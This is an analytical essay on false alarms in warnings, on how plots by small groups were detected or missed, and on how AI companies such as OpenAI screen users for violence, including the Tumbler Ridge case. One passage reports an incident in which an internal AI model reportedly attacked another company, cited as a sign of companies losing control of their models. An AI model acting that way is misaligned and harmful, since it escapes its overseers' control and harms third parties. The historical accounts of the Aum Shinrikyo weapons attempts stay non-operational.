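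It is hard to tell how much the false alarm in May affected Israel's response in October. *Complacent alert* attributes the late mobilization to a fear that calling up everyone would cause escalation, and to a belief that the Arabs were only holding an exercise. The army's chief of staff, David Elazar, had not stopped listening to warnings. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) recounts that he put the regular army on high alert on October 5 and reinforced the front line. Israel delayed the most expensive step, the full call-up. The May alarm may have made that step look more expensive, but several other beliefs also encouraged delay, and a single case can't show how much each one mattered.

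### Electric shocks, road salt and tornadoes

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms by threatening people with an electric shock. In one experiment, participants went through three successive warnings and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. His central finding was that a canceled threat left people less afraid of the next one. This does not show that they would ignore a siren, because people can take shelter without being very frightened.

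LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested decisions instead of fear, using the choices of 354 students who each played a road manager for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer aid recommended salting once the chance of freezing reached 10% for some students, and 20%, 30% or 40% for others. The share of its recommendations that proved unnecessary ranged from 68% in the most cautious version to 53% in the least cautious.

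Students with the most cautious aid trusted it less and made worse decisions, a moderate cry-wolf effect. But raising the aid's threshold from 20% to 30% brought no significant improvement, and at 40% students again followed the advice less, perhaps because the aid was now missing too many freezing nights. Other researchers cite this experiment as evidence both for and against the effect, and both readings are fair. The experiment compared high false-alarm rates only with slightly lower ones.

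In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. With other factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone took shelter, so they had to infer people's behavior from the casualties.

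Trainor and colleagues did ask about behavior, usually within a month of the event. Their results imply that the odds of a household taking any protective action were about 18% lower in counties where the false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher. Yet people had little idea what the ratio was. Nearly 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the true ratio was above 50% in most areas. It is unclear why people would respond to a ratio they misjudge so badly. Perhaps they learn from false alarms without keeping count, or perhaps counties with many false alarms differ in some way that the researchers did not measure. Only 11% of the households the researchers tried to reach took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the results.

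Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in a larger project. They surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and matched their answers to county tornado-warning records. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. But almost all respondents lived with frequent false alarms. The average ratio was about 88%, and for roughly 30% of respondents, every tornado warning in their county over five years had been false. We can therefore learn little from the surveys about how people would respond if false alarms were rare.

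Laboratory results on warnings unrelated to weather are also mixed. In a driving experiment, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both the more and the less reliable warning sounds. Some false alarms leave people more frightened. UC Irvine (2019) reports that a mistaken missile alert in 2018 left many people in Hawaii anxious for days after officials said there was no missile.

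Together, the studies suggest that very frequent false alarms can reduce people's response, but they don't support a rule that each one reduces trust by a fixed amount. People may also respond more slowly rather than ignore the warning. In Carnation, Washington, where an emergency alarm has repeatedly sounded by mistake, a resident told Nautilus (*Crying wolf in an age of alarms*) that she would now wait and try to find out whether it was real. The mayor drives to the evacuation site each time, but nobody follows him.

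According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, American forecasters have raised their threshold for tornado warnings. They now give fewer false alarms, but they miss more tornadoes and give less notice. Simmons sees merit in this change, but his 2009 estimates suggest that trading earlier warning for fewer false alarms would save few lives, because the two have about the same benefit.

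### Stated probabilities and explained errors

Listeners who stop responding after false alarms may be reasoning well. In an invented example, a listener thinks a warner is equally likely to be good, with half her alarms real, or poor, with one in 20 real. Her first alarm then has about a 28% chance of being real. After five false alarms, the odds are about 25 to 1 that she is a poor warner, and her sixth alarm has only about a 7% chance of being real.

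Whether 7% justifies a response depends on the alert rule, and the listeners' threshold may be higher than the warner's. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a shepherd who has more to lose from a wolf than his neighbors do. He may be right to keep shouting even after it no longer makes sense for them to come.

If the warner had said each time that the chance of an attack was 5%, five quiet outcomes in a row would be expected 77% of the time and would hardly damage her reputation. This is the main reason to attach a number to a warning, and experiments support doing so. When LeClerc and Joslyn's computer aid recommended salt at the correct threshold, students who saw only the advice acted in line with it 11% more often than students who got no advice. When the aid also gave the probability of freezing, the figure was 20%. *Cry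 Wolf or Equivocate?* also found, in a game with similar costs, that probabilities persuaded people to take precautions better than flat recommendations did, and that combining the two captured most of the benefit of each.

Giving a number also protects the person who gives the warning. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants and finds that people hesitate to warn of unlikely disasters because they expect blame if nothing happens. In one study, Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus, and were less willing to warn under their own names than anonymously. In another, the disaster never happened, and participants thought better of the person who had warned of it if she had said beforehand that it was unlikely.

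The evidence that explanations help is weaker. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open, on the grounds that transparency can reduce skepticism. That is plausible, since so many of Trainor's respondents took a false alarm to mean that someone had warned without cause. But in the same interviews, how people defined a false alarm did not significantly predict whether they took protective action. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* also tested explanations of how the risk figures led to the recommendation, and found little evidence that such explanations could replace the figures. Explaining afterward why a particular alarm was wrong might work better, but these experiments did not test that.

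### GPT-2, 2019

AI developers have been accused of raising false alarms since at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It gave no probability or date for these harms. OpenAI called withholding the model an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right.

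Critics objected at once. The digital rights group EFF thought OpenAI should have handled the release much better and criticized it for hinting at dangers without supporting evidence. *OpenAI's GPT-2* (Lowe, 2019) already discussed accusations that the company wanted publicity.

OpenAI then released larger versions in May, August and November. The delay would not have kept the technology from a determined group for long. OpenAI acknowledged in May that many others could already train a model like its second-smallest version. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, several outsiders reproduced all or part of the work during 2019, and one of them announced that he would release his copy in defiance of OpenAI.

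OpenAI released the full model that November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" in *GPT-2 1.5B release*. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but knew of no actual cases. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat.

So the feared use was possible, but after nine months nobody had found it happening on any scale. That doesn't make the warning false, because OpenAI never said that misuse would come within nine months. It also doesn't show that delaying the release prevented misuse, since there might have been just as little without the delay. OpenAI explained in November that misuse would become more likely as models wrote more reliably and coherently. This was a better forecast than the one in February because it included a condition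 that people could check. Criminals have since used much more capable models for fraud and extortion, which supports a warning about the technology in general but not about GPT-2.

The staged release was also meant as practice. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had to create them. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Both could be right, since a rehearsal is useful even if the danger is small. But people who mistake the rehearsal for an emergency will remember it as a false alarm.

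### Newer warnings and the charge of marketing

Dario Amodei, who helped announce GPT-2 and later became head of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that within two to three years, AI models might supply the missing steps that keep most people from carrying out a large biological attack. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards on a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help of this kind. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later. Neither company had definitive evidence that its model could give such help. By then the forecast had partial support, most of it from the companies' own tests. The absence of an attack would not refute the forecast, because it concerned what models could do.

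Warnings about cyberattacks have had better independent support. In December 2025 OpenAI warned that its coming models might reach its "high" level of cyber capability, and in February 2026 it classified one at that level. On its own, this would be a company confirming its own prediction, but by then criminals and state-sponsored hackers had used AI in real intrusions, and in June the cyber agencies of five governments gave a similar warning. None of these warnings included an estimate of how much damage to expect or by when, so it is hard to say what would have counted as a false alarm.

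The sharpest accusations that AI warnings are marketing followed a warning about AI systems acting on their own, not about deliberate attacks. In 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to go public, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that such warnings also advertise how powerful the technology is.

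In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) calls these warnings "criti-hype", meaning self-criticism that promotes the product. He complains that Coxon and Hubinger offered no evidence, that journalists repeated the number without asking for any, and that earlier alarms have not come true. The demand for evidence is fair. But Hubinger's ten-year forecast runs until 2036, and because it puts the risk at roughly 10%, humanity would probably survive even if the forecast were right. Jones also counts failed promises, such as Bill Gates's 2004 prediction that spam would disappear within two years. Those are a reason to doubt technology executives' forecasts in general, but they were not warnings.

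*AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, recounts a debate among editors at the news site TechCrunch about the companies' motives. Kirsten Korosec thought the warnings could show off a company's abilities even if nobody intended that, because investors may value a company more highly when its models seem dangerous. Sean O'Kane replied that recent incidents, including an attack by an internal OpenAI model on the AI company Hugging Face, looked more like companies losing control of their models than like polished promotion. Anthony Ha found Hubinger's number subjective and impossible to check, but gave Coxon credit for making a professional sacrifice.

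Ha's distinction is the most useful one. A company that gains from looking dangerous might issue a warning whether or not the danger is real, so the warning has a likelihood ratio close to 1. That makes it weak evidence of danger, but it is still a mistake to treat the company's profit motive as evidence of safety and dismiss the risk. Someone who resigns in order to warn people gives up a job, which is better evidence that he is sincere, though he may still be wrong. Test results that outsiders can repeat are better evidence of the danger itself.

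No published study appears to have measured a cry-wolf effect for AI warnings. The columnist Kevin Roose has said that people are starting to discount predictions of disaster because companies keep releasing new systems and the world hasn't ended, but that is his impression. The nearest evidence concerns the people who give warnings. In a survey by Caviola and colleagues, 500 AI researchers worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely catastrophe than for warning of a likelier, milder harm. A direct test would show a record of failed AI warnings to one group but not to another, then compare how many people in each group act on a new warning. The tornado studies are a poor substitute because people usually learn within hours whether a tornado came, while most AI warnings have no agreed date after which they would count as false.

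## How were earlier plots by small groups detected or missed?

A small group can prepare an attack without massing troops in plain sight, as Egypt had to do before it attacked Israeli forces across the Suez Canal in 1973. Only a handful of people may know what the group intends, and much of their preparation, such as renting a building or taking lessons, is legal and common. But small groups also buy unusual things, annoy their neighbors, break minor laws and talk, and these habits have given the police chances to stop them.

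### Aum Shinrikyo's five years of preparation

Aum Shinrikyo began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio and grew into a cult with about 10,000 members in Japan. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that an apocalypse was coming. After the cult won almost no votes in the 1990 parliamentary election, he decided to hasten the apocalypse. On March 20, 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,800, according to *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, from the Japanese security agency PSIA.

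When Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, the cult had been trying to kill large numbers of people for five years. A team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, interviewed key members, some of them on death row, and Philipp Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarizes what they learned. In 1990 the cult sprayed what it believed was botulinum toxin around two American naval bases, Narita airport, Japan's parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a cult building in Tokyo, but they had only a vaccine strain. Neighbors complained about the smell, and the police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack.

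Bleek thinks any one of several failings would have defeated the biological program. One was a lack of practical experience, since the man in charge had studied viruses and did not know how to work with bacteria. In Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig says that such work takes a "hands-on feel" and that making chemical weapons depends on it less. The cult did make sarin, and on June 27, 1994, members released it in Matsumoto, near the lodgings of three judges who were due to rule in a land case against the cult. Seven people died in the attack or soon after. The local police suspected a resident who kept chemicals at home.

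Takashi Kakimi, who oversaw the investigation of the cult for Japan's National Police Agency, published his account in 2025. A Nippon.com review, *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, summarizes what he says the police knew. By about August 1994, they had learned that one of those injured in the Matsumoto attack was a judge in the cult's case, that a cult affiliate had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin, and that a cult newsletter had mentioned sarin before the attack. In late September the agency heard about fumes that had killed plants near the cult's compound in Yamanashi prefecture. It ordered soil samples, and on November 16 its laboratory found sarin residue in them.

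Each of the earlier signs was weak evidence of intent. Companies buy chemicals for ordinary reasons, a preacher of the apocalypse may well mention a poison, and the judge's injury could have been a coincidence. Together, the signs were harder to explain away because they came from different sources. The soil sample was strong evidence, since a religious group has no innocent use for sarin. So doubt about the cult's intent can't have been the main thing holding the police back in the last four months before the subway attack.

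The police had other reasons to wait. A raid on a sarin plant could kill officers, who needed protective clothing from the Defense Agency. The police also wanted to use Tokyo's elite investigators, who had no jurisdiction because there was no known cult crime in Tokyo. The investigators gained jurisdiction in February 1995, when cult members in Tokyo abducted a notary office supervisor, who died in captivity. The police set the raid for March 22. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), Japanese police had evidence that the cult's leaders learned of the raid and planned the subway attack to disrupt it. Kakimi reports that six cult followers were serving in the Tokyo police.

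The Senate investigators found that in January an outside expert, Kyle Olson, had described Matsumoto as a dry run by unnamed terrorists and predicted that they would use sarin next in the Tokyo subway. One police officer nevertheless told the reviewer that nobody could have foreseen the attack. The Yomiuri Shimbun newspaper had also reported the residue on its front page on New Year's Day, according to FCCJ, the foreign correspondents' club in Tokyo.

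Danzig's team called the pursuit of Aum Shinrikyo "remarkably lax", but found that occasional police action had badly disrupted the cult's weapons programs. In 1990 the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The cult thought the arrests meant a raid was coming, so it dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. In July 1994, after residents complained of a smell, it refused to let the police into its compound but then apparently destroyed the truck it had used in the Matsumoto attack. The Senate investigators report a theory that losing the truck forced the cult to use a cruder method in the Tokyo attack.

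Bleek thinks this case supports a "broken windows" approach, in which the police respond firmly to smaller crimes to prevent larger ones. The 1990 arrests delayed the cult by only about two years, because it started again in 1992. But they took few resources, and the police didn't have to work out what Asahara intended.

### The leads before September 11

Al-Qaeda's attacks on September 11, 2001, killed nearly 3,000 people. American leaders had strategic warning of an attack, including an August 6 briefing for President Bush titled "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US". They had no tactical warning, although the FBI and the CIA held several leads that might have provided it.

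On July 10 Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, sent a memo to headquarters and to colleagues in New York. He had noticed that a surprising number of people of interest to investigators were attending flight schools in Arizona, and he suggested that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to the United States for training. He wanted the FBI to list the country's flight schools, contact them, discuss his theory with other agencies and seek visa information about applicants. No manager at headquarters saw the memo before the attacks.

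A month later, a flight school in Minnesota became suspicious of Zacarias Moussaoui, who wanted to learn to fly large jets despite little flying experience. Agents arrested him for overstaying his permitted time in the country. They wanted to search his laptop, but headquarters thought the evidence was too weak to ask for a warrant.

In January 2000, the CIA tracked two al-Qaeda members, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, to a meeting in Malaysia. By March it had information that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The two men did not go on a watch list until late August 2001. The FBI then treated the search for them as routine and had not found them by September 11, when both were on the plane that hit the Pentagon.

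Flying lessons were very weak evidence of a plot, because nearly all foreign students at American flight schools wanted only to fly. But Williams was proposing a way to learn more that took little effort, and even a low probability of a plot can justify that. Mihdhar and Hazmi were a much better lead because the CIA had already connected them with al-Qaeda. The FBI needed only to find them, without having to guess why they were taking flying lessons.

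The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, reported in 2004 that the Phoenix memo was not a warning about suicide pilots, and that Williams, who wrote it, had been thinking more of a bomb on an airliner. The commission did not believe that prompt action on the memo would have uncovered the plot, but thought it might have made the FBI take Moussaoui more seriously. It found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and considered the failure of imagination the most important.

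The commission's evidence fits bad management at least as well. An FBI supervisor in Minneapolis had imagined the attack quite accurately, and told headquarters he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center. *Spying Blind*, by the political scientist Amy Zegart, also points to management and organization, blaming the failure on the inability of the CIA and the FBI to adapt to terrorism.

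### Dahl's thwarted plots

A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center recommends studying plots that failed, because hindsight can't show that acting on a missed opportunity would have prevented a disaster. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) examines 176 such plots against American targets over about 25 years, including some that collapsed without intervention by the authorities.

Dahl found that the authorities usually stopped plots because an informant, an undercover officer or a member of the public gave them something specific, and rarely by piecing together scattered hints. He later reached a similar conclusion about more recent American cases, in which traditional police work had prevented the vast majority of unsuccessful attacks. As in his work on Pearl Harbor and Midway, he argues that preventing an attack takes precise tactical intelligence and officials willing to listen.

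His New York case illustrates both conditions. In the early 1990s the FBI had an informant, Emad Salem, among a group of Islamist militants in the city, but stopped using him in 1992 after a dispute over how he would work. In February 1993 men from the same circle bombed the World Trade Center. The FBI was then much more willing to work with Salem and took him back. He recorded the militants as they planned to bomb the United Nations building and two road tunnels, and agents arrested them in June.

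Dahl's conclusion is convincing as a description of how plots end, but less so as a rule for preventing them. Most foiled plots will naturally involve intelligence precise enough to foil them. It is also unclear how many of the 176 plots would have become attacks. Dahl acknowledges critics, including a research group at Syracuse University, who argue from prosecution records that the government has exaggerated the number of plots it foiled. When an undercover officer supplies the bomb, nobody can know whether the suspect would have obtained a real one. Careless plotters are also easier to catch, so any sample of foiled plots will overrepresent them.

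A better test compares plots that failed with attacks that went ahead. In an interview with the research consortium START, Dahl described such a project with Martha Crenshaw and Margaret Wilson, and said he expected the simplest techniques to be the most effective. Their comparison covers 121 jihadist plots in the United States and 314 in allied countries between 1993 and 2017, according to Stanford FSI's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States*.

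Aum also fits Dahl's rule imperfectly. Senior police officials accepted that the cult was dangerous, and they had a laboratory result tied to a particular place. They didn't know the target or date of an attack, but they could have raided the compound without knowing either.

### What attackers tell other people

An attacker who works alone has no accomplices to inform on him, but he may talk about his plans. Threat assessment specialists use "leakage" to mean any remark or sign, deliberate or not, that reveals to a third party that someone may intend violence. Silver, Simons and Craun (2018) looked for leakage in police files on 63 people who opened fire in public places in the United States between 2000 and 2013, and the FBI published their findings as *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters*.

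Just over half of the shooters (56%) had revealed their intent, including seven of the eight who were under 18. Some named a target, while others said only that they wanted to do harm. One talked to a gas station clerk about killing "a family".

Silver and colleagues also counted a wider set of "concerning behaviors", such as angry outbursts or signs of mental distress, and found an average of nearly five per shooter. The people who noticed them were mostly close to the shooter. Schoolmates noticed at least one in 92% of the cases involving students, and partners did in 87% of the cases where the shooter had a partner. The police noticed any in only 25% of all cases.

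Most of what these people noticed stayed private. In 83% of cases, someone spoke to the shooter about it, and in 54% at least one person did nothing. Someone reported a concerning behavior to the police in 41% of cases, but no bystander reported a case of leakage. Silver and colleagues suggest people may have feared overreacting or not known what the police would do. Loyalty probably matters too, as does disbelief, since a wife who hears her husband say something terrible has years of evidence that he is harmless.

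A later FBI study covered 52 lone terrorists who attacked in the United States between 1972 and 2015. Neavling's *FBI Study on 'Lone Offender Terrorism' Reveals Common Traits Among Attackers* reports that in every case, people around the attacker had expressed concern about his behavior. But someone else knew about the planning or preparation in only a quarter of cases, according to the security news site HSToday. Concern about a person's behavior is much weaker evidence than knowledge of his plans.

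These studies supply only half of a likelihood ratio, because they don't estimate how often other people say similar things and do nothing. The FBI counted 30 active shootings in 2017, a record at the time. If 56% of 30 attackers revealed their intent, that is about 17 people. Nobody knows how many people say something equally alarming in a year without acting on it. If one in 10,000 of America's roughly 250 million adults does, that is 25,000 people, and only about one in 1,500 of those who say such things would be an attacker. If one adult in 1,000 does, it would be about one in 15,000.

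Silver and colleagues compared the shooters with the general population only on mental health and suicidal behavior. They warn readers not to use their list to predict violence, and the few comparisons they made show why. They confirmed a diagnosis of mental illness in 25% of the shooters but could not tell whether many others had one. Other research suggests that 46% of American adults have a diagnosable mental illness at some point in their lives. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but they give no reason to treat a diagnosis as a warning sign.

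Suicidal behavior looks more informative. At least a third of the shooters had thought about or attempted suicide in the year before the attack, while about 4% of American adults had serious thoughts of suicide in 2015, which gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 8. But 4% of adults is ten million people, nearly all of whom need help and are no danger to anyone else.

The police files may also make attackers look unusually conspicuous, because detectives interview people who knew the killer but don't collect similar accounts of people who never attacked anyone.

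### Which signs would AI remove?

Many of the signs in these cases arose because plotters needed other people. A capable AI model could replace some of those people, but plotters would still need to obtain the materials and make the journey.

| Part of a plot | How it has exposed plotters | Likely effect of a capable AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding expertise | Recruits and outside experts who could talk | Fewer people need to know |
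| Asking for help | Suspicious instructors, undercover officers | Some questions go to the model, which may leave a record |
| Trial and error | Smells, accidents, complaints from neighbors | Probably less of it |
| Buying or stealing materials | Sellers, customs officers, thefts | Little change |
| Testing and travel | Noise, witnesses, border records | Little change |
| Talking about the motive | Family, friends, schoolmates | Little change, unless people confide in the model instead |

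The loss of requests for help would matter most. In Dahl's cases, informants and undercover officers were valuable because plotters had to bring other people in or ask them for things. Someone who can get advice from a model has less reason to approach a stranger who might work for the FBI. Moussaoui attracted attention because he had to ask human instructors to teach him. (State weapons programs are different, because a government can hire experts openly.)

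AI would probably shorten trial and error without ending it. The National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* describes terrorism as a craft learned through practice. The doctors who tried to set off car bombs in London and Glasgow in 2007 were better educated than the men who bombed London's transport system in 2005, but they lacked the earlier group's bomb-making skills. Their failure despite their education suggests that a lack of information was not the main obstacle.

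Aum also had problems that no adviser could have fixed. Its leaders exaggerated their projects' progress to please Asahara, and *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* argues that a paranoid, fantasy-prone group is badly suited to the scientific judgment such weapons require. A model that pointed out mistakes might still have spared the cult some of its failures, each of which gave the police another chance to detect it. But AI may also encourage people to try who would otherwise have given up, which could mean more inept plotters leaving traces.

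Many shootings involve little observable preparation, with or without AI. About a third of the shooters in the FBI study already owned a gun and did not appear to have bought it for the attack. Nearly three-quarters had a connection with the place they attacked, so they seldom needed to scout it. What the attacker said was the most useful sign in such cases, and he might now say it to a chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot would then have an exact record of his words, but it would know far less about him than his wife or a schoolmate would.

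A 2025 attack in Las Vegas left both traditional warning signs, such as purchases and travel, and a newer kind of evidence, chatbot records. On January 1, Matthew Livelsberger, an American special forces soldier, shot himself in a rented truck outside a hotel as the truck exploded. He had bought materials and driven from Colorado. The police said he had also asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already available online and had warned him against illegal activity.

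In May a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed Guy Bartkus, the man who had brought it there. The FBI said in a court filing that he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. It also accused Daniel Park of sending Bartkus chemicals and staying at his home for two weeks while they experimented. Park died in custody before any trial. If the accusation was right, Bartkus still had a human supplier, and someone could have noticed the purchases, travel and testing.

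In both attacks, the public learned of the chatbot use only afterward. OpenAI had noticed the attacker in the 2026 Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada and banned the account months before the attack. A few cases aren't enough to tell how often attackers use AI or how much it helps them. Chatbots are now ordinary tools, so some attackers would use them even if they gave no advantage, just as attackers use search engines and phones.

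Unlike a friend's memory, usage records preserve the exact words and the time, and nobody can reinterpret them after an attack. But a plotter who runs a freely downloadable model on his own computer leaves no record with any company. A company that does keep records can see a customer's questions but not what he buys, and the shop that sells him chemicals doesn't know what he asked.

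## Can AI companies recognize an attacker among their users?

A company that runs a chatbot has to find a few dangerous conversations among an enormous number of ordinary ones. Because attackers are rare, most of its automated flags will be wrong, and much therefore depends on how it handles flagged conversations.

### From an automated flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company deals with violent users of ChatGPT:

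1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. They include programs that sort text into categories, AI models that reason about a conversation, and tools that match files against known illegal ones.
2. Trained staff read what the systems flag, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behavior. They can dismiss the case, find a violation or pass it on for closer review.
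3. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI bans the user, closes the user's other accounts and tries to stop new ones. The user can appeal.
4. Investigators look harder at the few cases that might lead to serious harm, rating the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult ones.
5. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

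The last step is OpenAI's referral threshold, the standard for reporting a user to the police. It is higher than the standard for a ban, which makes sense under the alert rule because a mistaken referral may bring armed officers to an innocent person's door, a worse outcome than wrongly losing an account.

OpenAI acknowledges that automated systems may detect a worrying signal without fully capturing intent or nuance, and it relies on human reviewers for context. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the reviewers as a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages.

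Even a reviewer with plenty of time sees only what the user typed and did on the service. She can't see whether the user owns a gun, has frightened his family or has hurt anyone before. The police could often find this out within a day, but they only start looking after a referral. The company therefore has to decide whether a threat is credible before anyone has looked for this evidence.

Reviewers rarely have to guess at intent when they report child sexual abuse material, because possessing or sharing it is already a crime. US law requires these reports, and according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 of them to the American clearinghouse between January and June 2026. By contrast, a violent conversation is usually legal, and matters mainly as a sign of what the user might do later.

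### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself, according to Chiang (2026), in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* recounts that the company's automated system had flagged conversations describing scenarios involving gun violence, and that about a dozen employees reviewed them. Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* adds that some employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert Canadian police. OpenAI decided against it. To explain the decision, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president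 of global policy, wrote to Canadian ministers after the shooting that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

A threat is "credible" if the person means it and could carry it out, and "imminent" if they will do so soon. A serious threat to attack next year is credible but not imminent. By requiring both, OpenAI was in effect willing to pass on tactical warning but not strategic warning. Its staff may have applied the standard correctly, since the attack was more than seven months away. The FBI's research on active shooters suggests that such a standard will miss many attackers, because some who reveal their intent say only that they want to do harm.

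O'Leary wrote on February 26 that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referring accounts "several months ago", after consulting mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts. The new criteria take into account that a user may be about to commit violence without ever discussing its "target, means, and timing". She wrote that under these criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June.

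Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer repeated questions about the date of that change. "Several months" before late February would put it before the shooting. If so, OpenAI had time to reexamine accounts it had already banned, and apparently either did not do so or did not find this one. Sherman Kent's board made a similar mistake in 1962, when it did not reopen its Cuba estimate as new reports came in.

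O'Leary's assurance is also hard to evaluate, because it came from people who knew what the user later did. Fischhoff's experiments suggest that knowing the outcome would make the old messages look more alarming. A fairer test would apply the new criteria to every account that OpenAI flagged for violence in June 2025, with the names removed, and count how many qualify for referral.

The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. After the police named the shooter, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed. Banning people withdraws the company's help, but it also alerts potential attackers that they have been noticed, and the company may no longer be able to see what they do next.

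In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. By September, 37 lawsuits from victims' families, students and school staff were in federal court in California. The newest allege that employees recommended telling the police and that the company's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled them. OpenAI denies this, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

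British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). OpenAI then filed dozens of motions to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Days later, the province also sued the company for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

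The right fix depends on whether the disputed allegation is true. If reviewers misjudged the messages, OpenAI needed better criteria or more information. If the reviewers were right and executives overruled them to protect the company's image, a lower threshold would have helped only if someone had enforced it.

It is also uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Eby says it could have. But the police would have received a description of violent conversations by a user aged 18 or younger, with no stated plan, and would have needed grounds to act. Investigators are still examining the shooter's mental health care and her access to weapons at home.

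### Should companies report more users?

Eby wants a national minimum threshold for reporting, because he thinks AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own". Giansante agrees that reporting should be a legal duty. She argues that companies will tend to stay silent if they face no penalty for it. Banks must report transactions that may involve money laundering, and health professionals must report some dangerous patients, but neither group decides for itself when to report.

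Van Dort notes that OpenAI broke no Canadian law and would not have broken US law. The US Stored Communications Act lets a company disclose messages if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but does not require it to. The European Union's Digital Services Act does require large platforms to report serious threats to life or safety.

The legal scholar Michael Geist takes the other side in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*. He warns that low standards for reporting users would expose them to police investigations "or worse" and encourage companies to watch their customers more closely. He also doubts that the duty to report would stop at chatbots. Technology companies handle nearly everything people write, so the same reasoning would cover emails, text messages and stored documents. He would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and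 followed it. He wants the law to make companies publish their reporting standards and how many reports they make each year. If those standards proved too strict, governments could write uniform ones.

Many users share his worry about privacy. Futurism covered the angry reaction when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might report users who posed "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". A lower threshold could also leave companies with less evidence, because people who expect to be reported may stop confiding in a chatbot or switch to one that keeps no records.

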